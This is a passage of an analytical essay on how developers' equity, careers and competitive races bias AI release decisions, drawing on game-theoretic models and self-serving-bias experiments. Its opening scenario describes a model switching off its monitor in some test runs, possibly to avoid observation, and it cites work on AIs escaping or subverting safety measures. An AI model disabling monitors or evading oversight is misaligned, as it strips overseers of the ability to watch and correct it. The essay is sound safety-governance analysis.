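# How Ordinary Self-Interest Among AI Developers Weakens Safety Decisions

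## The case between malice and devotion to safety

The companies that build the most capable AI models also test them for danger, and their own managers decide whether to release them. Most of the people involved own a stake in the company, have careers that advance when its products succeed, and work toward a launch date. Discussions of AI risk often leave these facts out. Analysts usually begin with a threat model, a description of who or what could cause harm, how, and why. The developer in it tends to be either a villain who would misuse a powerful model or a guardian who would do whatever safety required. An *ordinary developer* falls between the two, as a person or company that builds AI, wishes no harm, and gives normal weight to its own money, career, standing and deadlines.

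### An unclear warning

Suppose a company plans to release a model next Tuesday. Its testers run a safety evaluation, which checks whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves badly. The model works on a long programming task while a second program monitors it, and in 6 of 200 runs the model switches the monitor off. One tester reads the logs and thinks the model was clearing an error that the monitor had caused. Another thinks it was avoiding observation. A better test would take three weeks, but customers have delivery dates and a rival will probably launch within the month. Everyone who meets to discuss the result, including both testers, holds equity in the company, meaning shares or options that staff usually earn over time ("vest") and that rise and fall in value with the company.

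The example is fictional, but Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes a similar dispute from a chief executive's point of view: the safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the chief financial officer expects a shortfall that quarter. Real developers also get unclear results. Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of the company's risk thresholds, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

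A malicious developer who saw the six logs would hide them, and would care what they meant only insofar as the behavior might be useful or someone else might find out. A developer devoted to safety would postpone the launch, run the better test and accept the lost revenue. (Even this developer might release on Tuesday if it honestly judged that waiting would hand the market to someone more dangerous, so a release does not by itself reveal a motive.)

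The ordinary developer holds a meeting, where someone reasonably asks whether the test was flawed and someone else points out that the model behaved well in 194 runs. Nobody proposes rechecking the evaluations that the model passed. The company launches the model on Tuesday, adds an alert for disabled monitors, and describes the result in a paragraph of the system card, the document in which a company reports the testing and known risks of a model it releases. Nobody has lied and each step has a reason, but the company has reached the outcome everyone wanted before they read the logs.

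### Knowing trades and sincere underestimates

That meeting could have gone wrong in two ways, and the minutes might look identical. Perhaps the product lead privately put the chance of serious damage at one in twenty and went ahead because the benefit of the launch to them outweighed the risk to them. This knowing trade is the conduct of an amoral calculator, a decision-maker who breaks a safety rule when they expect to gain more than they lose. Or perhaps the product lead left the room believing that the chance was one in two hundred, and would have believed a higher figure had no launch depended on it. This sincere underestimate comes from self-serving bias, the tendency to judge whatever benefits oneself as fair, true or safe while believing the judgment is objective. Psychologists have repeatedly produced this bias in laboratory experiments.

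A safeguard that stops a developer who judges the risk accurately may do little to stop one who sincerely underestimates it. Suppose a law makes a company pay $1 billion if its model causes damage. A product lead who correctly puts the chance of damage at one in twenty sees an expected cost of $50 million and may decide to wait. One who puts it at one in two hundred sees $5 million and launches. Lawmakers could raise the penalty tenfold to offset the error, but they would first have to know how large it was. Appeals to conscience are no better, because someone who sincerely thinks the model is safe already has a clear conscience. It is more promising to have someone with no stake in the launch read the logs, or to write down before the test which result would stop the release.

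Those measures are weaker against an amoral calculator, who can choose easy tests or hide the worst logs from the outside reader. Penalties do deter such a person, but only if somebody can find out what happened. That requires inspections and protection for staff who speak up.

People also drift from knowingly accepting a risk to no longer believing it exists. A manager who accepts a small risk once, and sees no harm follow, may come to think the risk was never there. Sociologists call a related process in organizations the normalization of deviance.

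Public statements about danger do little to show whether AI developers knowingly trade safety for gain or have persuaded themselves that their choices are safe. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. These statements don't establish a knowing trade, because companies selling shares have legal reasons to disclose every risk they can think of, and a person may hold a high estimate for AI in general but a conveniently low one for their company's next model. Amodei and others may also believe that having a careful company at the front makes everyone safer, which could be correct but is also very convenient for people who work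 at such a company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says that people in the Silicon Valley bubble "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity", and that someone immersed in it might not ask the right questions.

### How a model reaches release

A company publishes its main rules in a safety framework, which describes the risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic published the first, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The frameworks also became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

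OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages in a model's development and release. During research, engineers confine the model to sandboxes, which are computing environments closed off from other systems. The company then lets its staff use the model while testing it for bad behavior and monitoring closely. Finally, the company releases the model to customers, with further protections against misuse and against harmful behavior by the model itself.

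The framework is supposed to turn a test result into an obligation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that in September 2026 the company concluded that its Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown security holes, even in many strongly defended systems, and work out how to exploit them with little human direction. That conclusion required stronger safeguards. But someone first had to judge whether the test results met the threshold, and an interest in launching the model can influence that judgment without anyone breaking a rule.

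At Anthropic, several people and groups share this judgment. The Frontier Red Team examines each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and the company may then delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also provides for Risk Reports, including rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the plan that follows from it. Sharma notes, however, that the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds relatively little to the risk that other developers already create.

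The trust has five trustees, whose personal gain Anthropic has tried to separate from its financial results. Its powers are considerable but indirect. Ortutay reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors on its own, and other shareholders elect three in a vote where the founders hold a 50.1% majority. The trust and the holders of its special share nominate the seventh, who also needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, observed that the trust "cannot determine the everyday decisions of these directors" and would have to remove them if it disagreed. The people with the least to gain from a launch are therefore far removed from the review of the logs.

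Most of the people closest to the logs have a conflict of interest, meaning that they gain from one answer to a question they must judge. The term describes their position and doesn't accuse them of wrongdoing. Still, the conflict limits how much an outsider can infer from a reassuring system card, which the developer writes about its own model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this companies "checking their own homework". Bringing in outsiders only partly solves the problem, because developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot with four outside groups working on its premises, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes terms on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

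### What an on-time release is worth

Staff equity has become very large. Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering at $83 a share, with trading due to begin on November 19, 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) calculates that, at that price, the shares underlying staff options and restricted stock units (promises of shares that mature over time) were worth $232.5 billion, an average of about $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees.

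The average may overstate what a typical employee holds, because early staff have far more than recent hires and former employees may hold part of the pool. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) relays estimates that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 hold more than $100 million, while *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee…* (Fore, 2026) cites a count of at least 400 with more than $100 million. The average also leaves out the price staff must pay to exercise their options, but at an average of $2.91 a share, this takes only about $5 billion off the total. Even so, the sums are large enough to matter to almost anyone. The share price closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading, which added about $7.5 million to the average holding.

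The timing of stock sales also affects employees' incentives. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day, and another 35% becomes eligible after the company reports its 2026 earnings, according to Fore. An employee who plans to sell at the first chance gains if the price stays high until then, while one who must hold for years will share the loss if a released model does serious damage. Equity can therefore favor caution as well as speed, but shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, however great the harm to others. The seven founders, with about $19.9 billion each, have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledge reduces their personal gain, but each would still keep about $4 billion, and the causes they support would receive more if the share price were higher.

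OpenAI's staff have similar reasons to care about deadlines. The company let current and former employees sell about $7 billion of shares at a valuation of $852 billion, and in June 2026 it filed confidentially for a listing, as Li Jia reported in *IPO前再套现* ("Cashing out again before the IPO"). Its chief financial officer has told staff that it will list in 2027, or sooner if growth holds, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. Because the listing date depends on growth, people in every department have a reason to dislike product delays. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had already cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to Wilson (2026) in *AI liquidity*.

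Other gains are harder to measure in money. A manager asking for a promotion can cite a launch, which is visible and has a date, but not a disaster that never happened. Researchers want credit for being first, and companies want to rank well against their rivals. In August 2026, Anthropic had just overtaken OpenAI in revenue while OpenAI's losses widened. A tester who asks for three more weeks because of six ambiguous logs is asking colleagues to give up some of these gains, and will need their goodwill next time.

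### Earlier attempts to sort developers

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that works on limiting the harm that misaligned AI could do, drew up one of the more useful typologies. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, distinguished four regimes by how much care a developer can and will take:

- In the "safety case" regime, the developer aims for a chance below 1% that its AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and below 5% if the model tries hard to subvert the safety measures.
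- The "rushed reasonable developer" cares about the risk but is in such a hurry that it cannot carry out precautions carefully or err on the side of caution.
- The "rushed unreasonable developer" is incompetent at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them.
- In the "existential war" regime, the developer faces an enemy whose victory would be as bad as an AI takeover, and takes risks accordingly.

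Shlegeris thought competition would probably keep developers from meeting the safety-case standard, and he worried that too much planning assumed a responsible developer with a substantial lead. The essay's title comes from a version of the unreasonable case in which ten employees take the danger seriously while the company pays it lip service. Their precautions survive only if they are cheap and inconvenience nobody. This can happen without anyone wanting a catastrophe, and self-interest may not fully explain it. A commenter, drawing on experience at Google, argued that information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organization of more than a thousand people.

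In August 2026, Shlegeris drew the distinction differently in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. One kind of developer shares the safety advocate's beliefs and preferences but acts under constraint, such as a dangerous competitor a year behind. Another has "limited political will" and puts much less weight on the same risks. This developer may hold different beliefs about how likely the harm is, or it may have different values, for instance because it counts commercial gains that the advocate does not. Shlegeris recommends evidence for a difference in beliefs, and expects a developer who is persuaded to be grateful for it. A difference in values calls for leverage, such as valued employees who can threaten to quit.

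This is close to the division between sincere underestimates and knowing trades, but Shlegeris's simplest case assumes that good evidence will correct a mistaken belief. A belief that suits the person who holds it is harder to correct, because the interest that produced it also affects how that person reads the next set of logs. Shlegeris partly allows for this, and expects the evidence on misalignment to be confusing enough for developers to discredit some of the concern.

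The constrained developer raises a similar problem. A constrained developer could truthfully say "We share your aims, but our rivals leave us no choice", but this is also what an ordinary developer would find most comfortable to believe about itself. The company makes its own estimates of how close the competitor is and how bad it would be to lose, and it profits when both estimates are high. Redwood Research's model suggests a way to tell the two cases apart. If each further gain in capability is worth less than the last, a developer who really is constrained should spend more on safety as its position improves. If a developer widens its lead and still doesn't schedule the same three-week test, lack of time was probably not why it left the test out before.

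## Formal models of private gain and shared risk

A developer who wishes no harm may still accept far more risk than everyone else should want. Simple arithmetic shows how large the difference can be, and economists' models show how it changes when people work in companies and companies compete. Such models only work out what follows from their assumptions, so they can't establish that anyone at an AI company behaves this way, but they help identify which facts would matter.

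### The risk one person accepts

Suppose a product lead decides alone whether to release a model. (All the numbers here are fictional.) Releasing it brings the product lead a gain, g, of $200,000 in equity, bonuses and better prospects. If a catastrophe follows, the product lead suffers a loss, L, which includes their own death and which they value at $10 million. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected loss is p × L, so a product lead who cares only about themselves releases the model whenever p is below g/L, which is 2%.

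A gain of $200,000 is modest for this industry. At Anthropic's offering price, a launch that raised the share price by half a percent would bring the average employee about $220,000.

Society gains $10 billion from the release and would lose $10 quadrillion in the catastrophe, or about $1.25 million for each of eight billion people. The highest acceptable risk is again the gain divided by the loss, which is one in a million. The selfish product lead accepts a risk 20,000 times as high.

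Few people are that selfish, so suppose the product lead also gives some weight, w, to everyone else's gains and losses. If society's gain is G and its loss is S, the product lead's limit becomes (g + wG) / (L + wS). A weight of one millionth raises the gain only to $210,000 but raises the loss to about $10 billion. The limit falls to about 2.1 in 100,000, which is still 21 times society's limit.

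| Weight on everyone else | Highest risk accepted | Multiple of society's limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 in 100 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.1 in 100,000 | 21 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 in 1,000,000 | 1.2 |

The result is sensitive to this weight. At one millionth, the product lead would pay only $1.25 to save a stranger's life, and most people would pay more. At one ten-thousandth, they would pay $125, and the gap almost disappears. But the calculation also assumes that concern for one stranger scales up to eight billion, and people's feelings probably don't work that way.

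The size of the catastrophe has little effect on the ratio between the two limits. If the catastrophe cost a tenth as much, both limits would rise about tenfold, and the product lead's would still be about 21 times society's. The ratio depends mainly on how the private gain of $200,000 compares with the weighted public gain of $10,000. The order of the limits can also reverse, since an official who takes the blame for accidents and gets nothing from a successful launch may be more cautious than society should want.

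Katja Grace makes a similar argument in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). In one of Grace's examples, someone must choose between deploying the largest model so far and calling off the project, and thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. This person values humanity's future a lot, but not ten times more than their career, so they deploy it. At a risk of 1%, they would deploy it even if they valued humanity's future 99 times as much as their career. Grace adds that the harm may come decades later, after the person has enjoyed the gain for most of a lifetime.

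### Why an employee stays silent

Most employees can't stop a release on their own. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the release will cause the catastrophe, and expects that objecting would cost them $200,000 in lost promotions and unvested equity. That cost is certain, but the objection has only a 1% chance of changing the decision. It prevents the catastrophe only if it changes the decision and the release would otherwise have caused the catastrophe, which is a one in a million chance.

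If the tester gives everyone else a weight of one millionth, avoiding the catastrophe is worth about $10 billion to them, and a one-in-a-million chance of avoiding it is worth about $10,000. That is a twentieth of what the objection costs, so the tester stays silent. For society, the same objection is worth about $9.9 billion after subtracting the expected loss from a 1% chance of losing the release's benefits.

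If this tester could decide alone, they would block the release, because a risk of 1 in 10,000 is well above their limit of 2.1 in 100,000. A hundred employees could all want to block the release and still keep quiet.

The tester would speak up if the chance of changing the decision were above 20%, if objecting cost less than $10,000, or if the risk seemed greater than 1 in 500. Under this model, testers therefore stay silent about small or doubtful risks, but not about a danger that is obvious to everyone at the company. An employee may also expect the company or a rival to take the same risk regardless of what the employee does, which, as AI Impacts points out, makes the harm from going along seem even smaller.

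### How an estimate shrinks on its way up

When an employee does report a concern, other people may soften it before it reaches the decision-maker. Suppose a company will not release a model with more than a 1% chance of causing serious damage, and a tester puts the chance at 4%. The estimate passes through four reviewers, and each finds reasons to lower the figure they receive by 30%. It falls to 2.8%, then 1.96%, 1.37% and finally 0.96%, which is below the limit, so the company releases the model.

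If the reviewers shaded the figure by 10% each, an estimate of about 2.6% would reach the top and the release would stop. Experiments on self-serving judgment give some idea of how much people shade their estimates. The error also grows when each reviewer starts from a figure that someone else has already lowered. If all four reviewers instead read the tester's logs separately, each shaded the estimate by 30%, and the company took the average, the result would be 2.8%.

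This error multiplies the effect of private gain. A product lead whose limit is 2.1 in 100,000, and who sees only 24% of the original estimate, will approve risks of up to about 8.7 in 100,000, which is 87 times society's limit, and believe the decision was careful. The lead could correct the figure if they knew how much the reviewers had lowered it, but reviewers who sincerely believe their own estimates can't tell them.

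### How decent employees can make a reckless company

Unlike the product lead, a company has no life to lose. If it counts only its own money, bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad to it, because both leave the shareholders with nothing. Suppose a company must choose between a launch with a 5% chance of ending the world and a delay with a 6% chance of bankrupting the company. On financial grounds alone, it should launch. Nearly everyone who works there would prefer the delay, but the company may launch anyway.

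Selective hiring could lower a company's average estimate of catastrophic risk without anyone changing their mind. If five people on a staff of ten put the risk at 10% and the other five put it at 1%, the average is 5.5%. If three of the more worried people leave and the company replaces them with people who put the risk at 1%, the average falls to 2.8%. This can happen even if managers never ask candidates about catastrophe, because worried people may not apply, or interviewers may prefer candidates who "fit the culture".

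A company can also divide information so that nobody sees the whole danger. One team may know that the model switched off a monitor, another that it behaves differently when it detects a test, and a third that a planned evaluation no longer fits the schedule. Each team could reasonably regard what it knows as minor, and ordinary confidentiality rules would be enough to stop the teams from combining their information.

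Dissenters also have trouble acting together. If all the engineers refused to work on a launch, the company could not go ahead. An engineer who refuses alone may lose their job and delay the company for some time while it finds a replacement. Often the company won't need to fire anyone, because people who feel ignored quit, which leaves the next person to object with fewer allies.

This can happen without anyone planning it, because companies under competitive pressure tend to keep the habits that help their finances, whether or not anyone understands why they help.

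Employees may also go along with a risky launch because they think a more careless company would otherwise take their company's place. Employees at every company can believe this, even though it can't be true for all of them.

Selection and silence are also hard to rule out, because someone who finds no bias in a company's hiring can always propose a subtler one. It would help to know whether the people who leave are more worried than their replacements, and whether staff who see all the test results judge the risk differently from staff who see only some. Without such evidence, the argument establishes that a company can be reckless without reckless employees, but not how often this happens.

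### Harm that a company cannot pay for

Legal liability has a similar limit. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed people and firms that can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability from an accident exactly like a $30,000 one, since they lose everything either way.

Suppose a firm spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x) × harm. If a risk-neutral firm is liable for any accident it causes but its assets are smaller than the harm, it minimizes x + p(x) × assets. It therefore spends too little on care, and a firm with very few assets spends nothing. Limited assets may also lead a firm to take up activities it should avoid. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with assets of only $100 million builds a nuclear plant that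 could cause billions of dollars in losses.

The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it took less than proper care. Taking proper care then removes the firm's liability completely instead of just making an accident less likely. Shavell shows that this can be enough to make a firm take proper care even when its assets are somewhat less than the harm it could cause, but not when they are far less.

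A hypothetical AI company with assets of $100 billion would find a release worth $1 billion attractive at any risk of ruin up to 1%. If the catastrophe that ruined it would cost $10^16 in total, the company takes into account only one hundred-thousandth of the harm. Doubling its assets would lower the highest risk it would accept only to 0.5%. The same company could pay in full for an accident that cost $50 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit could make it appropriately careful about such an accident. Liability and insurance are therefore much more promising for accidents of this size than for the worst catastrophes.

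### Races between developers

Competition adds another private gain, because a cautious company may lose the market to a faster one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

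A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is called "enmity". A team with e = 0.5 thinks a rival's success is half as good as its own. Enmity could equally measure hostility or an ordinary wish to win.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that gives up a little safety becomes more likely to win, which raises its expected payoff by s × e/μ per unit of safety given up. It also makes disaster more likely if it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 1/n per unit when there are n equally placed teams. The teams stop cutting safety when this gain and loss are equal, at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, they keep full safety.

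With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2 and the chance is 80%. If e falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety, but five still face a 60% chance of disaster. Nobody knows how to measure μ or e for real companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The formula does show that teams can make disaster likely even if they all regard it as the worst outcome and don't hate each other.

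Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the danger. If the two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a narrow advantage cuts safety to protect it.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The firms believe that building it first would be enormously valuable, but an unsafe system could be catastrophic for everyone. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms devote more of them to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

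There is also a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also reduce the risk when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above the critical number it increases the risk.

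### When customers reward safety

Competition can also push the other way. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model and several firms that build products with it, such as rival travel agencies using a chatbot that sometimes gives bad legal advice. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety, and the firms negotiate fees with it. Each firm can then pay for more safety training before competing for customers. The firms, not the provider, bear the cost of accidents.

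Tsoy finds that the agencies invest more in safety than would maximize industry profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. Under Tsoy's formulas, when five agencies sell moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), an agency's own profit is about 2.3 times as sensitive to its accident costs as industry profit would be if all the agencies acted together.

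More competition doesn't always produce more safety, because additional rivals also reduce each firm's profits and therefore its gain from investing in safety. Total investment can fall as a result. The provider may also invest too little, because its fees don't capture all the benefit that its safety work brings to others. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI is more like the provider than the travel agencies, at least when it sells models to other businesses.

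Tsoy's result and the race models are compatible because in both, firms invest in whatever wins business from rivals. Competition favors safety when failures are frequent and visible, and when the firm that could prevent them also bears the losses. It favors speed when the first firm to finish gains most of the reward and the failure is a rare catastrophe. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that AI access won't let one firm drive out the others. Both assumptions fit a market for chatbots that sometimes give bad advice better than they fit a race to AGI.

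### The objection from shared fate

Developers would die in a global catastrophe along with everyone else, so self-interest can prevent very dangerous releases, but it still allows many that are far too dangerous for everyone else. A person with $10 million to lose would turn down $200,000 to run a 10% risk, because the expected loss is $1 million. But the product lead's limit of 2% already included their own death. Even if they valued their life at $1 billion, their limit would be 1 in 5,000, which is 200 times society's.

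Rivals weaken this protection further. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three companies moving from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe caused by any of them would destroy the value of all three. Gan calculates that under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, the companies wait another month if doing so lowers the accumulated hazard (the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe) by at least 0.0025. A racing company waits only if the month lowers it by at least 0.083, or 33 times as much.

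| Gan's scenario | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for being ahead | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 69 months | 6% |

When being ahead brings no reward, the companies' fear of losing their own stakes makes them almost as cautious as the common rule would make them. The contest for the prize therefore seems to cause most of the extra risk, but this depends on how Gan sets up the comparison. If companies keep competing but count all the hazard from their own research, instead of a third of it, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%. The average of both ways of dividing up the effect attributes about 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule to the contest, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

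The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions, not findings. Gan takes them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusts the strength of the contest until the companies race at the assumed speed. Even the common rule serves only the companies' interests, because it leaves out losses to everyone else.

A stronger reply to the objection is that a shared catastrophe may not affect the decision. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) compares deploying AGI first with letting a rival do so. Let V be the value of the AGI, π the probability that it is safe, D the loss from a catastrophe and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is −(1 − π)D. The catastrophe term cancels out because it is the same in both payoffs. Deploying first therefore has the higher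 expected payoff whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

Suppose that π is 90%, deployment costs $10 billion and a catastrophe costs $1 trillion. Deploying is worthwhile in itself only if the AGI is worth more than about $122 billion, but it beats coming second once the AGI is worth about $11 billion. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

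A developer who thinks its own AI would be safer than a rival's has a further reason to hurry, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If the rival's chance of success in the example were 85% instead of 90%, going first would avoid an expected loss of $50 billion. That would justify the $10 billion cost of deployment even if the AGI had no commercial value. This reason becomes stronger as the potential catastrophe gets larger. It is sound if the developer's AI really is safer, but self-serving bias could easily lead a developer to see a five-point advantage that doesn't exist.

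The size of the catastrophe cancels out in Tan's model because Tan assumes that if one side waits, the other deploys just as early and with the same risk. If both can wait, they gain time to make the AI safer, and the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

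Whether both sides will wait depends partly on how quickly each can see the other stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh describe two firms that each decide when to permanently stop developing a technology, while continuing to profit from what they have already built. If another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 2% but carry a 3% chance of disaster, the firm would rather stop, provided its rival does too. When each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, they may keep developing until disaster strikes. If each firm has too little trust that its rival is rational, both always continue until disaster.

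The apparent conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases danger comes from a difference in what developers learn. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how close a rival is but cannot respond to its restraint, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that learns a rival has stopped can stop too.

A later model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), allows firms to slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. In this model, self-interested firms race when the risk of disaster is low. At intermediate risk they may race or hold back, and at high risk, racing at full speed regardless of the danger is no longer a stable outcome. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their most advanced AI models, since a firm may build a large lead before its rival can react.

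Self-interest can therefore produce restraint if the danger is great enough, the firms recognize it, and they can watch each other. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know how the risk rises as capabilities outrun safety. But if four reviewers have reduced a firm's risk estimate to 24% of the original, its leaders may think they are in the low-risk case, where racing makes sense, when an accurate estimate would have persuaded them to slow down.

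## Laboratory experiments on self-serving judgment

The four reviewers who each lowered a risk estimate by 30% were fictional, but psychologists and economists have measured how much self-interest biases real people's judgments. The researchers usually give two groups the same evidence but different reasons to want a particular conclusion.

Researchers can detect bias by randomly assigning people to opposing sides, even when nobody knows the right answer, such as the true chance that a new AI model will cause serious damage. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, points out that if the two sides' predictions then differ systematically, at least one side is wrong, though researchers can't tell which from the difference alone.

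### Two sides of the same lawsuit

Babcock and Loewenstein ran the best-known experiments of this kind with several colleagues and reviewed them in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). Two students play the parties to a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist is suing a car driver for $100,000 over a road accident. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas, and each knows that the other has read them. Before negotiating, each privately writes down what a fair settlement would be and guesses how much a judge who read the file awarded. (The judge awarded $30,560.) They then have 30 minutes to settle, and they lose money to legal fees in every five-minute round that ends without a deal.

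*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned participants to play plaintiff or defendant. The plaintiffs' guesses at the award averaged almost twice the defendants'. Plaintiffs had no strategic reason to guess high, because defendants never saw the guesses and the researchers rewarded accuracy.

Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, describes a 1995 version of the experiment in which some students learned their role before reading the file, while others learned it only after reading the file and writing down their estimates. Everyone knew their role by the time they negotiated, but the students who had known it from the start settled more slowly and less often. Much of the difficulty in settling therefore came from knowing the role while reading the evidence. Testers at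 an AI company may be open to a similar bias, because they usually know the launch date before they read the logs.

The size of this effect is uncertain. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment on computers. People who knew their role first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in 1995, and small enough that the statistical comparison favored no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication successful overall. They also found that the self-serving weighing of legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of role on settlement.

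Babcock and colleagues also tested a way to reduce the bias. They had 98 MBA students negotiate the same case for marks in a course, and asked half of them to list the weaknesses of their own side beforehand. The list reduced the average amount by which plaintiffs' guesses exceeded defendants' from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35% to 4%. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected the other side to be biased but thought they were not.

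Later tests of the list found less benefit. Stark and Milyavsky (2019) tried it with 468 students from 12 American law schools, who played lawyers for one side or the other, and reported the results in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*. The list reduced the bias in the students' predictions of what a court would decide, but not in their judgments of a fair settlement. Stark and Milyavsky also describe a study of practicing lawyers with real cases, in which researchers could not reproduce the benefit. Those researchers suspected that people with more invested in a case are harder to correct. Staff who have spent months building a model may resemble the practicing lawyers more than the students.

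People acquire the bias quickly. Spamann had 391 law students argue an insider-trading case in a mock Supreme Court, and most had known their side for 40 minutes or less. More than half of those who argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than one in five of those who argued against it. The students answered an anonymous survey after the argument, when loyalty to their side could no longer help them. In two of the semesters, Spamann reminded half of the students to answer as "a neutral, sober observer", but the reminder had no detectable effect.

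### Paying people to be accurate

Someone who repeats a client's position may not believe it. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tried to separate what people say for their side from what they believe.

The first experiment tested 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms, with an average of five years' experience. Each auditor read five accounting problems to which the rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The company group's own valuations also leaned toward the company, though not by a statistically significant amount.

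An eight-point difference is modest, but a few words about an imaginary client were enough to produce it. These auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after auditing Enron, and their consent forms were titled "Auditor independence and bias".

To test whether such judgments are sincere, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people to negotiate the sale of a fictional company, E-Settle, in groups of four. Each group had a buyer, a seller, and an agent for each of them, and all four read the same information. The buyer and seller publicly stated what the company was worth, and each agent publicly endorsed or revised their own side's figure. Each agent then wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. The experimenters asked agents to be as impartial as they could, and paid them an extra $3 if this private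 figure came within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

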